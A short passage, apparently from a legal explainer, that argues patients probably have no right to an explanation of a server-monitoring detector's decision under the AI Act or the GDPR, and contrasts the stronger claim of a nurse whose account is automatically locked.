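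The patients probably have no right to this explanation under either law. Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply because the detector is not high-risk, and the GDPR right covers automated decisions about a person, whereas the detector made a decision about a server. A nurse would have a stronger claim if the detector had automatically locked her account because of how she used it and she lost shifts as a result. She could then ask the hospital to explain the procedure it actually applied to her data.
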